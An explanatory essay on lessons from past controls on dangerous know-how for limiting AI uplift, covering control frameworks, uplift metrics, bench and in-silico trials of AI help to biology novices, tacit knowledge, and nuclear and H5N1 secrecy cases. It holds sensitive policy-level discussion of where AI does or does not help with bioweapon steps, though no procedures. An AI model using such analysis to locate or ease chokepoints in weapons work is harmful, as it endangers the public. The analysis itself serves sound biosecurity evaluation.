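# What earlier attempts to control dangerous know-how teach about limiting AI uplift

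## What it means to control know-how

Governments and companies use laws, licences and technical safeguards to control dangerous know-how, which means trying to keep people from making or using things like weapons and illegal drugs. For a long time, the work was too difficult for most people. Making a working firearm took a machinist, and making a synthetic drug took someone with laboratory experience. As kits, computer files and cheap machines have taken over parts of the work, governments have classified findings, licensed exports of technical data, banned the posting of gun files, restricted ingredients and required machines to block certain jobs.

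General-purpose AI models can explain a procedure, answer follow-up questions about it and, increasingly, carry out parts of it. Limiting that help is a new version of the problem of controlling know-how, and it is an open question how much of the decades of experience with older controls applies.

### Information, know-how and materials

Information is whatever someone can write down and copy, such as a formula, a drawing or a design file. Know-how is the ability to complete a task. A person can have the drawing and still lack the know-how, partly because know-how includes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from a teacher and find hard to write down. Materials are the ingredients, parts and equipment the task requires.

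Information, know-how and materials differ in how they can be controlled. Information is easy to copy, and nobody can recall it once it has spread. Know-how travels with people when they train others or change jobs. Materials have to be bought, shipped and stored, so they tend to leave a trail. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that much of the export-control regime around the Chemical Weapons Convention concentrates on prohibited chemicals and their precursors (weapon ingredients that also have lawful uses), and much less of it on information about how toxic they are or how to produce them. The differences in how each can be controlled may explain that focus.

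The skill barrier between information and know-how is the training or experience a person needs before instructions become usable. Several things can lower it. A kit arrives with the hard steps already done at the factory. A ready-made file contains the designer's decisions, so the user makes none. A cheap machine replaces manual skill. A patient tutor leaves the work to the learner but answers questions and spots mistakes. AI models are most like the tutor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the relevant information on biological and chemical weapons is already online, but says that models let novices find it and put it in context faster, can troubleshoot live over video and audio, and can supply some tacit knowledge. Such a tutor can lower the barrier, a little or a lot, for almost anything, whereas a kit or a file lowers it for one product.

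### From intention to harm

Someone who intends harm has to learn a method, acquire what it requires, make the product and use it. Different controls act at each step. Secrecy, export licences for technical data, bans on publishing instructions and refusals by AI models act on learning. Rules on ingredients, licences for buyers and a duty on sellers to report suspicious purchases act on acquiring. Checks built into machines and manufacturing services act on making. Policing, guards, detection equipment and the threat of punishment act on use, and medical treatment and repair limit the damage afterwards. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) divides a chemical or biological attack more finely, into eight steps (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

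An offender has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a would-be offender has a 90% chance of learning enough, then a 50% chance of acquiring the materials, a 20% chance of making the thing work and a 50% chance of using it as planned. The overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 4.5%. A perfect textbook would raise the chance of learning enough to 100%, but the total only to 5%. Help that tripled the chance of making the thing work would raise the total to 13.5%. The effect of a new source of help therefore depends heavily on which step it improves. Likewise, a control that halves the chance of success at any one step halves the total, as long as the offender has no way around it. This is why people designing controls look for a chokepoint, meaning an item, step or supplier that almost no one attempting the task can avoid.

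How early to act is a matter of judgment. Anderljung and Hazell note that controls on capabilities are often blunt because they apply well before any harm occurs, when little is known about a person's purpose. A question about the best ways into a computer network may come from a thief or from the person paid to defend it. Police and courts mostly act later, when they have more facts. Anderljung and Hazell think early controls are justified where later ones are inadequate and the potential harm is large, as with nuclear weapons.

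Early controls can also become less effective over time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, a rule aimed at a fixed level of capability has to cover more and smaller developers, eventually perhaps private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want more effort spent on what they call adaptation, which assumes a capability will spread and tries to make harmful use harder, reduce the harm or repair it.

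### Four conditions

Whatever step a control acts on, the case for it rests on four premises, though its defenders seldom spell them all out.

1. Need: the people of concern need the controlled thing in order to do the harm.
2. Reach: the control keeps the thing from them.
3. No ready substitute: they cannot easily replace it.
4. Acceptable cost: the burden on lawful users and on freedoms is bearable.

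A control reduces harm if it meets the conditions of need, reach and lack of a substitute. If it also meets the condition of acceptable cost, the reduction in harm justifies the control's drawbacks.

The argument fails if any one of its four premises is false, as an invented example shows. Most apartment doors in a city have the same old lock, which burglars can open with a key cut from one particular blank. The council restricts sales of the blank to licensed locksmiths. If most burglars climb through windows, the need premise fails, because the licence hardly affects them. If they use keys but order the blanks from abroad, the reach premise fails. If a blank for another lock fits after five minutes of filing, burglars have a ready substitute. And if the rule stops burglars but makes every tenant who loses a key wait two weeks for a new one, the burden on tenants may be too great.

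The premises are also in tension. If the council licensed every kind of blank to deal with the substitute, far more tenants would wait.

How widely a control on an AI model applies depends heavily on who holds the model. A refusal built into a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, applies to everyone who uses it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter its trained parameters, so a refusal built into one applies only to people who don't remove it.

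The substitute condition is already in law. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation) requires large developers to assess "catastrophic risk". The definition excludes information that anyone could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI model the statute deals with. A developer can therefore leave out information found in a library book, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. Some companies do treat rivals' models as substitutes. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a research organisation's analysis of company policies, describes safety frameworks that let a developer lower its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. For a single company this is the ordinary substitute argument, but if every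 company adopts it, the least careful developer sets the level of safeguards for all of them.

For the cost condition, Anderljung and Hazell offer a rough formula. They call the problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

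In the city example, suppose burglars buy one blank for every thousand bought lawfully, and a burglar's purchase does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. The value ratio is then 0.5. A total ban stops everyone alike, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5, which means the ban destroys twice as much value as it saves. A licence that stops 90% of the burglars' purchases and 10% of the others has a targetedness ratio of 9 and a product of 4.5, so it saves 4.5 times as much value as it destroys. The formula omits the expense of running the scheme, and it works poorly for burdens on privacy or speech, for which people do not usually set a value per transaction.

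### Judging whether a control worked

Suppose the council reports a year later that sales of the blank have fallen by 80%. That figure measures supply, but the purpose was to reduce burglaries. Those may not have fallen, because burglars may have switched to windows or other blanks. Switching to another source, ingredient, method or place after a control takes effect is called displacement. If displacement is only partial, the control still does some good.

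Suppose burglaries did fall by a fifth. The council still needs to know what would have happened without the licence. If landlords were replacing the old locks anyway, burglaries might have fallen just as much, so a neighbouring city with the same locks and no licence would be a better comparison than last year's figures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI misuse. It uses expected harm as its basic measure and separates the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds.

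A single figure taken soon after a control starts can also be misleading. A control can look excellent after six months and useless after three years, once people have found a way around it. Other controls take years to have an effect because old stocks have to run down first.

### Uplift

In the AI debate, controls are supposed to limit uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Because uplift is a comparison, no test of a model by itself can measure it. For example, a model that writes flawless instructions gives no uplift to someone who would have found equally good ones in an afternoon.

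Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn the definition into an experiment. Some participants do a task with ordinary tools such as web search, others do it with the model as well, and the model also does it alone, which shows whether the people contributed anything. Uplift is then a ratio:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it

A U of 1 means no gain. If no one succeeds without the model but some people do with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new kind of offender possible. Because U is a ratio, it doesn't show the absolute size of the gain. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a U of 5, though the second adds ten times as many successes.

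A comparison group can change how much uplift a study appears to show. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and a consultancy, non-experts wrote attack plans with a model or with public tools only, and specialists graded the plans without knowing which tools had been used. Model-assisted plans sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. That study covered only written plans. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested hands-on work, and the volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol. Without that group, the researchers might have credited the model with a success it contributed little to.

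Results can be quite different for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a study in which novices did eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks entirely on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The measured uplift then depends on what "the other resources" include. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* measures a model's help to novices against unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were common. Other developers compare a new model with models already on the market. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that under the market comparison each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. If each of seven successive models adds 10% to the risk left by the one before, each step looks small,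 but together they nearly double the risk. A baseline fixed in the past reveals this growth, but it is a poor guide to what withholding one more model would achieve today, when a would-be offender can turn to the others. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless it is reported with its baseline.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

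### The limits of historical comparison

The history of export control has no comparison group, and the cases are too few and differ in too many ways for statistics to sort out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, and looks at instances of non-compliance in each. Any such list includes only the violations that came to light, because successful smugglers have no reason to reveal themselves and governments may keep secret the breaches they discover.

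When a control persuades someone to give up at the learning step, there is no arrest and no file. The record looks the same when a control is useless because nobody wanted to do what it restricts. Even where the danger is real, years without an attack are weak evidence that a control works. Suppose that without any control an attack of some kind would occur on average once in twenty years. The chance of ten years without one would be about 61%, and a control that halved the rate would raise that chance only to about 78%. The record for AI is even thinner. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) finds that incident reports specific to AI are too scarce to support robust quantitative analysis.

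The effects of drug controls are easier to measure, because people buy and use drugs every day and researchers can track prices, purity and hospital admissions month by month. The best-measured controls therefore concern a trade. A drug producer who loses an ingredient has customers waiting and so has a reason to find a substitute quickly. Someone planning a single attack may also look for a substitute, but may instead wait or drop the idea.

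## How much instructions can do without skill

A control on instructions meets the need condition only if instructions are what would-be offenders lack, and people who study weapons have long disagreed about this. Some think a competent person with the right documents will work out the rest. Others think the documents are the easy part and that people fail because they lack hands-on experience.

### What people cannot learn from a page

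The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea of tacit knowledge into the study of science, describing it as knowing more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins gave the standard example in 1974. He followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser and found none that had succeeded from written sources alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in contact with people who had already built one.

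*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity group SecureBio, distinguishes weak, somatic and communal tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that an expert could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic knowledge is skill with the hands and eyes, such as a baker's feel for dough. Communal knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know part of a job. An AI model can plausibly supply much of the weak kind, but it can do much less to give someone somatic knowledge.

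Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, applied the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. Weapons designers told them that calculation alone never settled whether a new design would work. Designers had to judge how far they could depart from designs that had already passed a test, and newcomers learned that judgment over years of working beside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought the spread of the bomb looked more like repeated invention than copying. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, yet both countries needed years and large programmes of their own.

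Knowledge that exists only in practitioners disappears if they retire without training successors. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore argued that if states stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for long enough, the weapons would become partly "uninvented", even if every document survived. They said "partly" because a later builder would know that a bomb is possible, and would have a large literature and much better computers. But if they are right, classifying weapons drawings protects only some of what a builder needs, and perhaps not the scarcest part.

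### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how far the open literature could take someone toward a nuclear weapon. It asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience to design one using only unclassified sources. The "Nth country" in the experiment's name was whichever state might get the bomb next. Two physicists worked on the design at any one time, and a third replaced one of the original pair early on. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and laboratory staff sent back the result it would probably have given.

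The physicists chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb and finished their design after about two and a half years. They later said that the laboratory's specialists thought it would have worked and produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The government released a heavily censored version of the report in 2003.

The experiment is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept a few able physicists from producing a workable design. It provides little evidence about the later steps, because nobody built anything or had to obtain the nuclear material, which has always been the expensive part. The participants were also trained physicists, so the result doesn't extend to the general public. And because the staff supplied experimental results, the pair never had to run an experiment themselves or deal with one that failed through clumsiness or bad equipment, which is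 where a lack of tacit knowledge would have hurt them most.

A crude first bomb probably requires less judgment than the compact, reliable warheads MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees designed. The experiment therefore doesn't refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, although people often cite it as if it did.

### Programmes with money and trained staff

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had money, buildings and a willingness to kill, which the Livermore physicists lacked. In the early 1990s it had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited members with scientific training. Its biological programme tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but no one is known to have died. Scientists later analysed samples from a 1993 anthrax release in Tokyo and identified a strain used in animal vaccines. The chemical programme killed people with the nerve agent sarin,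 which members released in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured many more.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 study published by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The researchers concluded that the group's biological programme had failed and that its chemical programme was more capable than its attacks suggested.

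Governments have also struggled to build biological weapons. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, draws on interviews with scientists from the former Soviet and American programmes. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but when managers moved production of an agent to a new plant, experienced staff had to come in person because the paperwork was not enough, and the work still took years. Iraq's much smaller programme produced poor-quality weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley blames much of this on how the programmes were organised. Secret programmes keep their staff apart, so people who need to learn from each other can't, and scientists who fear their superiors hide failures.

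These cases show that money and documents do not guarantee a weapon, but not that better instructions would have made no difference. Releasing a vaccine strain looks like a mistake of knowledge, so some failures blamed on missing hands-on skill may have come from bad information that a competent adviser could have corrected. States also wanted large, dependable arsenals. A group with smaller ambitions can manage with less, as Aum did when it killed people with a chemical programme that was poor by military standards.

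### AI at the laboratory bench

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the first controlled test of the skill barrier in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters.

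Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. They received goals but no procedures, and had to choose their materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

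Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

That doesn't show that AI made no difference. With nine successes overall, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are about as consistent with AI greatly lowering the success rate as with AI greatly raising it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

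The AI group appeared to do better on partial progress. 68.8% of them succeeded at keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but it is only weak evidence because the researchers added it after seeing how few people had finished.

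Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think it helped them less, while the people without it grew more confident that it would have helped. If much of the difficulty is manual and visual, video may teach the skills better than text.

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. Superforecasters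 came closest, at 8% and 16%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found the trial less reassuring than did the many people who took it as proof that tacit knowledge protects us. They went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, and looked at a task that begins with a planning decision at the computer and continues with work by hand. In the original records, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the work by hand.

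But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. The success rate by hand is 21% if all 56 people are counted (12 of 56) and 41% if only those 29 are (12 of 29). The other 27 had started from a bad plan, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

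This strongly affects how long the result will stay true, because newer models can correct bad advice but can do little about poor manual skill. The 41% is a best case, however, because participants who ended up with a workable plan may have been more able, and those with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway. Even at 41%, most people with a workable plan did not succeed.

The few other published bench trials are small, short or both. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days getting bacteria to produce a human protein. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in AI's favour about one time in four.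 Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

Perhaps the most useful finding from Los Alamos is anecdotal. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, and it kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to text.

### AI on paper and on screen

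The gains look much larger when the tasks involve no physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The study's 4.16-fold gain compares odds, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is a large gain, although novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

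Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four sets of questions. On three of them, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may not have been quite even. Models working alone often did better than novices using them.

On one set of problems, participants with AI scored lower than those without, 53% against 58%, though the gap was too small to mean anything. The researchers had given every participant the key published paper for these problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of AI's value lay in finding the right source, so giving everyone the source removed the advantage. An omission in the participants' instructions and some refusals by the models also made the result harder to interpret. If they are right, though, part of the benefit these studies measure comes from AI's help in finding sources.

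The results of attack-planning trials have changed as the models have changed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two tests of earlier models. An OpenAI study of 100 people found that using GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain over the internet. In a RAND exercise, AI made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans.

More recent results come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. To test its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the attempt. The 12 biologists using the new model averaged 4.3 critical failures. Ten using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, and a group using the still older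 Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6. The new model's users did significantly better than six biologists with only the internet. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best one still had two critical failures.

The older model scored better than its successor, which suggests that the results are noisy. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to do its 16 hours of work, while the others had three. In five further runs without a biologist, the new model averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as with one. Anthropic stresses that there would still be a significant gap between writing even a perfect procedure and carrying it out.

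For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported a stronger result on a defensive problem. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to protect crops against an imagined plant disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist outscored all three teams with a specialist. They did in 16 hours what graders thought would otherwise take an average of 72.5 working days. Yet when five teams of non-experts planned attacks with the same model, every plan had critical gaps, and the teams found the model least helpful for acquisition and production.

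The UK's AI Security Institute has done research somewhat closer to laboratory practice. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports the institute's finding that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible procedures for recovering a virus. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that AI-written procedures have proved workable in a laboratory. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, though that finding alone does not measure uplift.

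### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between written and hands-on tasks. Graders can mark a written plan correct even if its author could never carry it out, and someone in the lab can spoil a correct plan in dozens of small ways. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the standard test questions in technical language, so a model's score shows how well it answers someone who already knows what to ask. A beginner may ask the wrong question and fail to notice a wrong answer.

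That suggests people with some training might gain more than complete beginners, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues this. Anthropic's expert testers had the opposite impression. They found Mythos Preview most helpful in areas the user knew little about, though one warned that people may just be bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

AI could give beginners the larger relative gain and experts the larger absolute gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that it raises a beginner's chance of success from 1% to 2% and a trained biologist's from 40% to 50%. The beginner's chance doubles while the biologist's rises by only a quarter, but if both intend harm, the biologist's extra ten percentage points add far more risk than the beginner's one. There are many more beginners, however, which increases their share of the total risk.

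The age of the models in the Active Site trial also matters, since most dated from the first half of 2025. In an account published by METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's senior authors counted four new frontier models launched while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author wants a new one every six months and says the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger problem than the shortage of money.

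As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a randomised bench trial that used a model from late 2026 or one whose participants were trained biologists. The lack of trials with trained biologists is the more serious gap, because they have the least left to learn. Once they knew the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of an AI group to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those estimates before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures had begun with bad advice. Anyone convinced by that reanalysis will find the estimates low.

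### Is the skill barrier overrated?

Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the strongest claim that instructions can replace much of the skill, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety tests rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because much of what experts call tacit can be put into words, and motivated people without formal training have completed difficult technical projects before. In their view, a model that can supply those words therefore removes much of the barrier. They had models give guidance on recovering a live virus from purchased DNA, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that existing models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

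Jia and colleagues reach a similar view by asking how long each skill takes to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, that running a whole procedure in the right order takes weeks to months, and that only diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that teenagers learn the basic techniques for competitions. Calling all of these skills "tacit knowledge" makes the easier ones seem as hard to learn as the hardest.

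Accurate guidance does not guarantee that a beginner can follow it. In the one large trial where beginners had to act on such guidance, about 5% finished the core tasks. They also had a stocked laboratory, legal materials and no reason to hide, none of which an attacker could count on. Students learn quickly partly because teachers stand next to them. However, the trial's participants worked fixed hours for hourly pay, while a determined person might persist for years.

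Part of the trial does support Jia and colleagues, however. Growing human cells was thought to depend heavily on skills passed on in person, yet 55% of the beginners with only the internet managed it. But a low skill barrier doesn't necessarily make AI more dangerous, because AI adds little if most people can already learn the task from videos. AI text also adds little when a task depends on trained hands. Uplift should be greatest for someone who can do the handwork but lacks an expert's judgment about what to try or why it failed. That describes a trained biologist working outside their speciality much better than a beginner.

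The need condition therefore probably holds only weakly for beginners using mid-2025 models. It may hold more strongly for people who already have bench skills, but no one has measured this yet.

Machines could make instructions more useful to unskilled people by taking over the handwork. OpenAI has had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. Scientists in Shanghai have built AutoDNA, a laboratory where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people still built AutoDNA, prepared and restocked its supplies, and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner also notes that its demonstrations covered only work with DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The person making the request needs less skill because the people who run the laboratory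 supply that skill.

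## Secrecy: keeping dangerous findings from being published

A scientist with all the practical skill for a job may still lack one finding, and the most direct control is to keep that finding from becoming public. The state or the scientists themselves can do this through control at the source, which means withholding a discovery before outsiders can read it. An export licence is narrower because it governs sending information to foreigners, and a ban on posting gun files applies after the files are already out. Control at the source avoids having to recall information, but someone has to recognise the danger in time and keep anyone else from releasing the same discovery.

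The US government has mostly let scientists publish. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of federally funded basic research circulate freely unless the government classifies them. Classification normally covers what the government owns or pays for, but two laws also cover private work.

### Private work as a state secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, treats all information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone writes it down, even if that person worked it out alone and no official has classified it. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, The Progressive magazine's account of its fight with the government, objected that the law let officials suppress anyone's information on the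 subject, not just their own.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must withhold publication and the patent if the head of an interested agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page notes that this applies even to inventions that a private person made and wholly owns. Some secrecy orders only forbid export, while the strictest forbid all disclosure. An order lasts a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely.

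At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures. The latest count, 6,543 for fiscal 2025, comes from less authoritative sources, including *Your patent sucks*, a video about secrecy orders. It fits the official series, since *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated since it first appeared, gives 102 new orders and 30 lifted, and 6,471 + 102 − 30 is 6,543.

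The total makes the system look more secretive than it is. Of the 356 new orders in 2024, 145 restricted only exports. Few orders apply to people with no government connection, with 18 such orders in 2025.

The best evidence on what secrecy orders achieve comes from the Second World War, when the patent office imposed more than 11,000. A 2019 study by the economist Daniel Gross found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that would have built on the hidden ones. Inventors bring their findings to the patent office, an advantage that few other controllers of information have. Someone who publishes in a journal instead never goes through the office.

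### The Progressive case

The hardest test of the born-secret rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works as an argument against official secrecy. Howard Morland, a freelance writer and anti-nuclear campaigner with no security clearance, had pieced it together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. Officials who saw the draft offered to rewrite it without the restricted data. *The H-Bomb Case* recounts that the magazine refused, and on 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

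Later that month Warren heard both sides and granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to hold until trial. The government had argued that the article would help foreign powers get the hydrogen bomb, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (Papers Past). The magazine replied that Morland had used only public sources, so there was no secret left to protect. The government answered that an assembled explanation is different from scattered facts, and that some of the key ideas were not public.

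In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it some dead ends. His argument concerned uplift to a state that already had scientists, and it is more plausible than one about amateurs would have been. The two Livermore physicists had, after all, needed only the open literature to design a simpler bomb.

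The secret came out before the trial. A researcher for the magazine's side found weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake and left on open library shelves. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, then set out similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin paper, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government moved to drop its case the next day. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days. The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

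The control failed on reach because the order bound one magazine, while anyone else could do the same reading. It also failed on the substitute condition once Hansen's letter was in print. The government may even have made things worse by suing, because it showed every reader that Morland was close to the truth. Need was doubtful too, since according to Christianson in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, none of the articles gave much more than a general description, without the detail needed to design a weapon, let alone build one.

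The case left a weak precedent because the government withdrew before any higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren held that the hydrogen bomb article met the stricter test two justices had set in that case, which required grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The born-secret rule is still law, and nobody knows whether it would survive a constitutional challenge. A dispute over encryption research in the same period was mainly about export law.

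### Two influenza papers

Scientists faced a similar decision in 2011, this time about their own work. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Fouchier's team sent its paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka's team sent theirs to Nature.

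In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not require this, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government never set up a workable system for doing so.

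Influenza researchers paused this kind of experiment in January 2012, and in February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay. The board reconsidered in March, after receiving revised manuscripts and hearing more about how the findings might help people watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The revised manuscripts made clear that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had not died. The board now supported publishing both papers, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. They appeared in May and June.

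By then, little was left to keep secret. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in September 2011, and editors, reviewers and board members had all read the manuscripts. The board became involved only after the experiments had succeeded and the results had begun to circulate.

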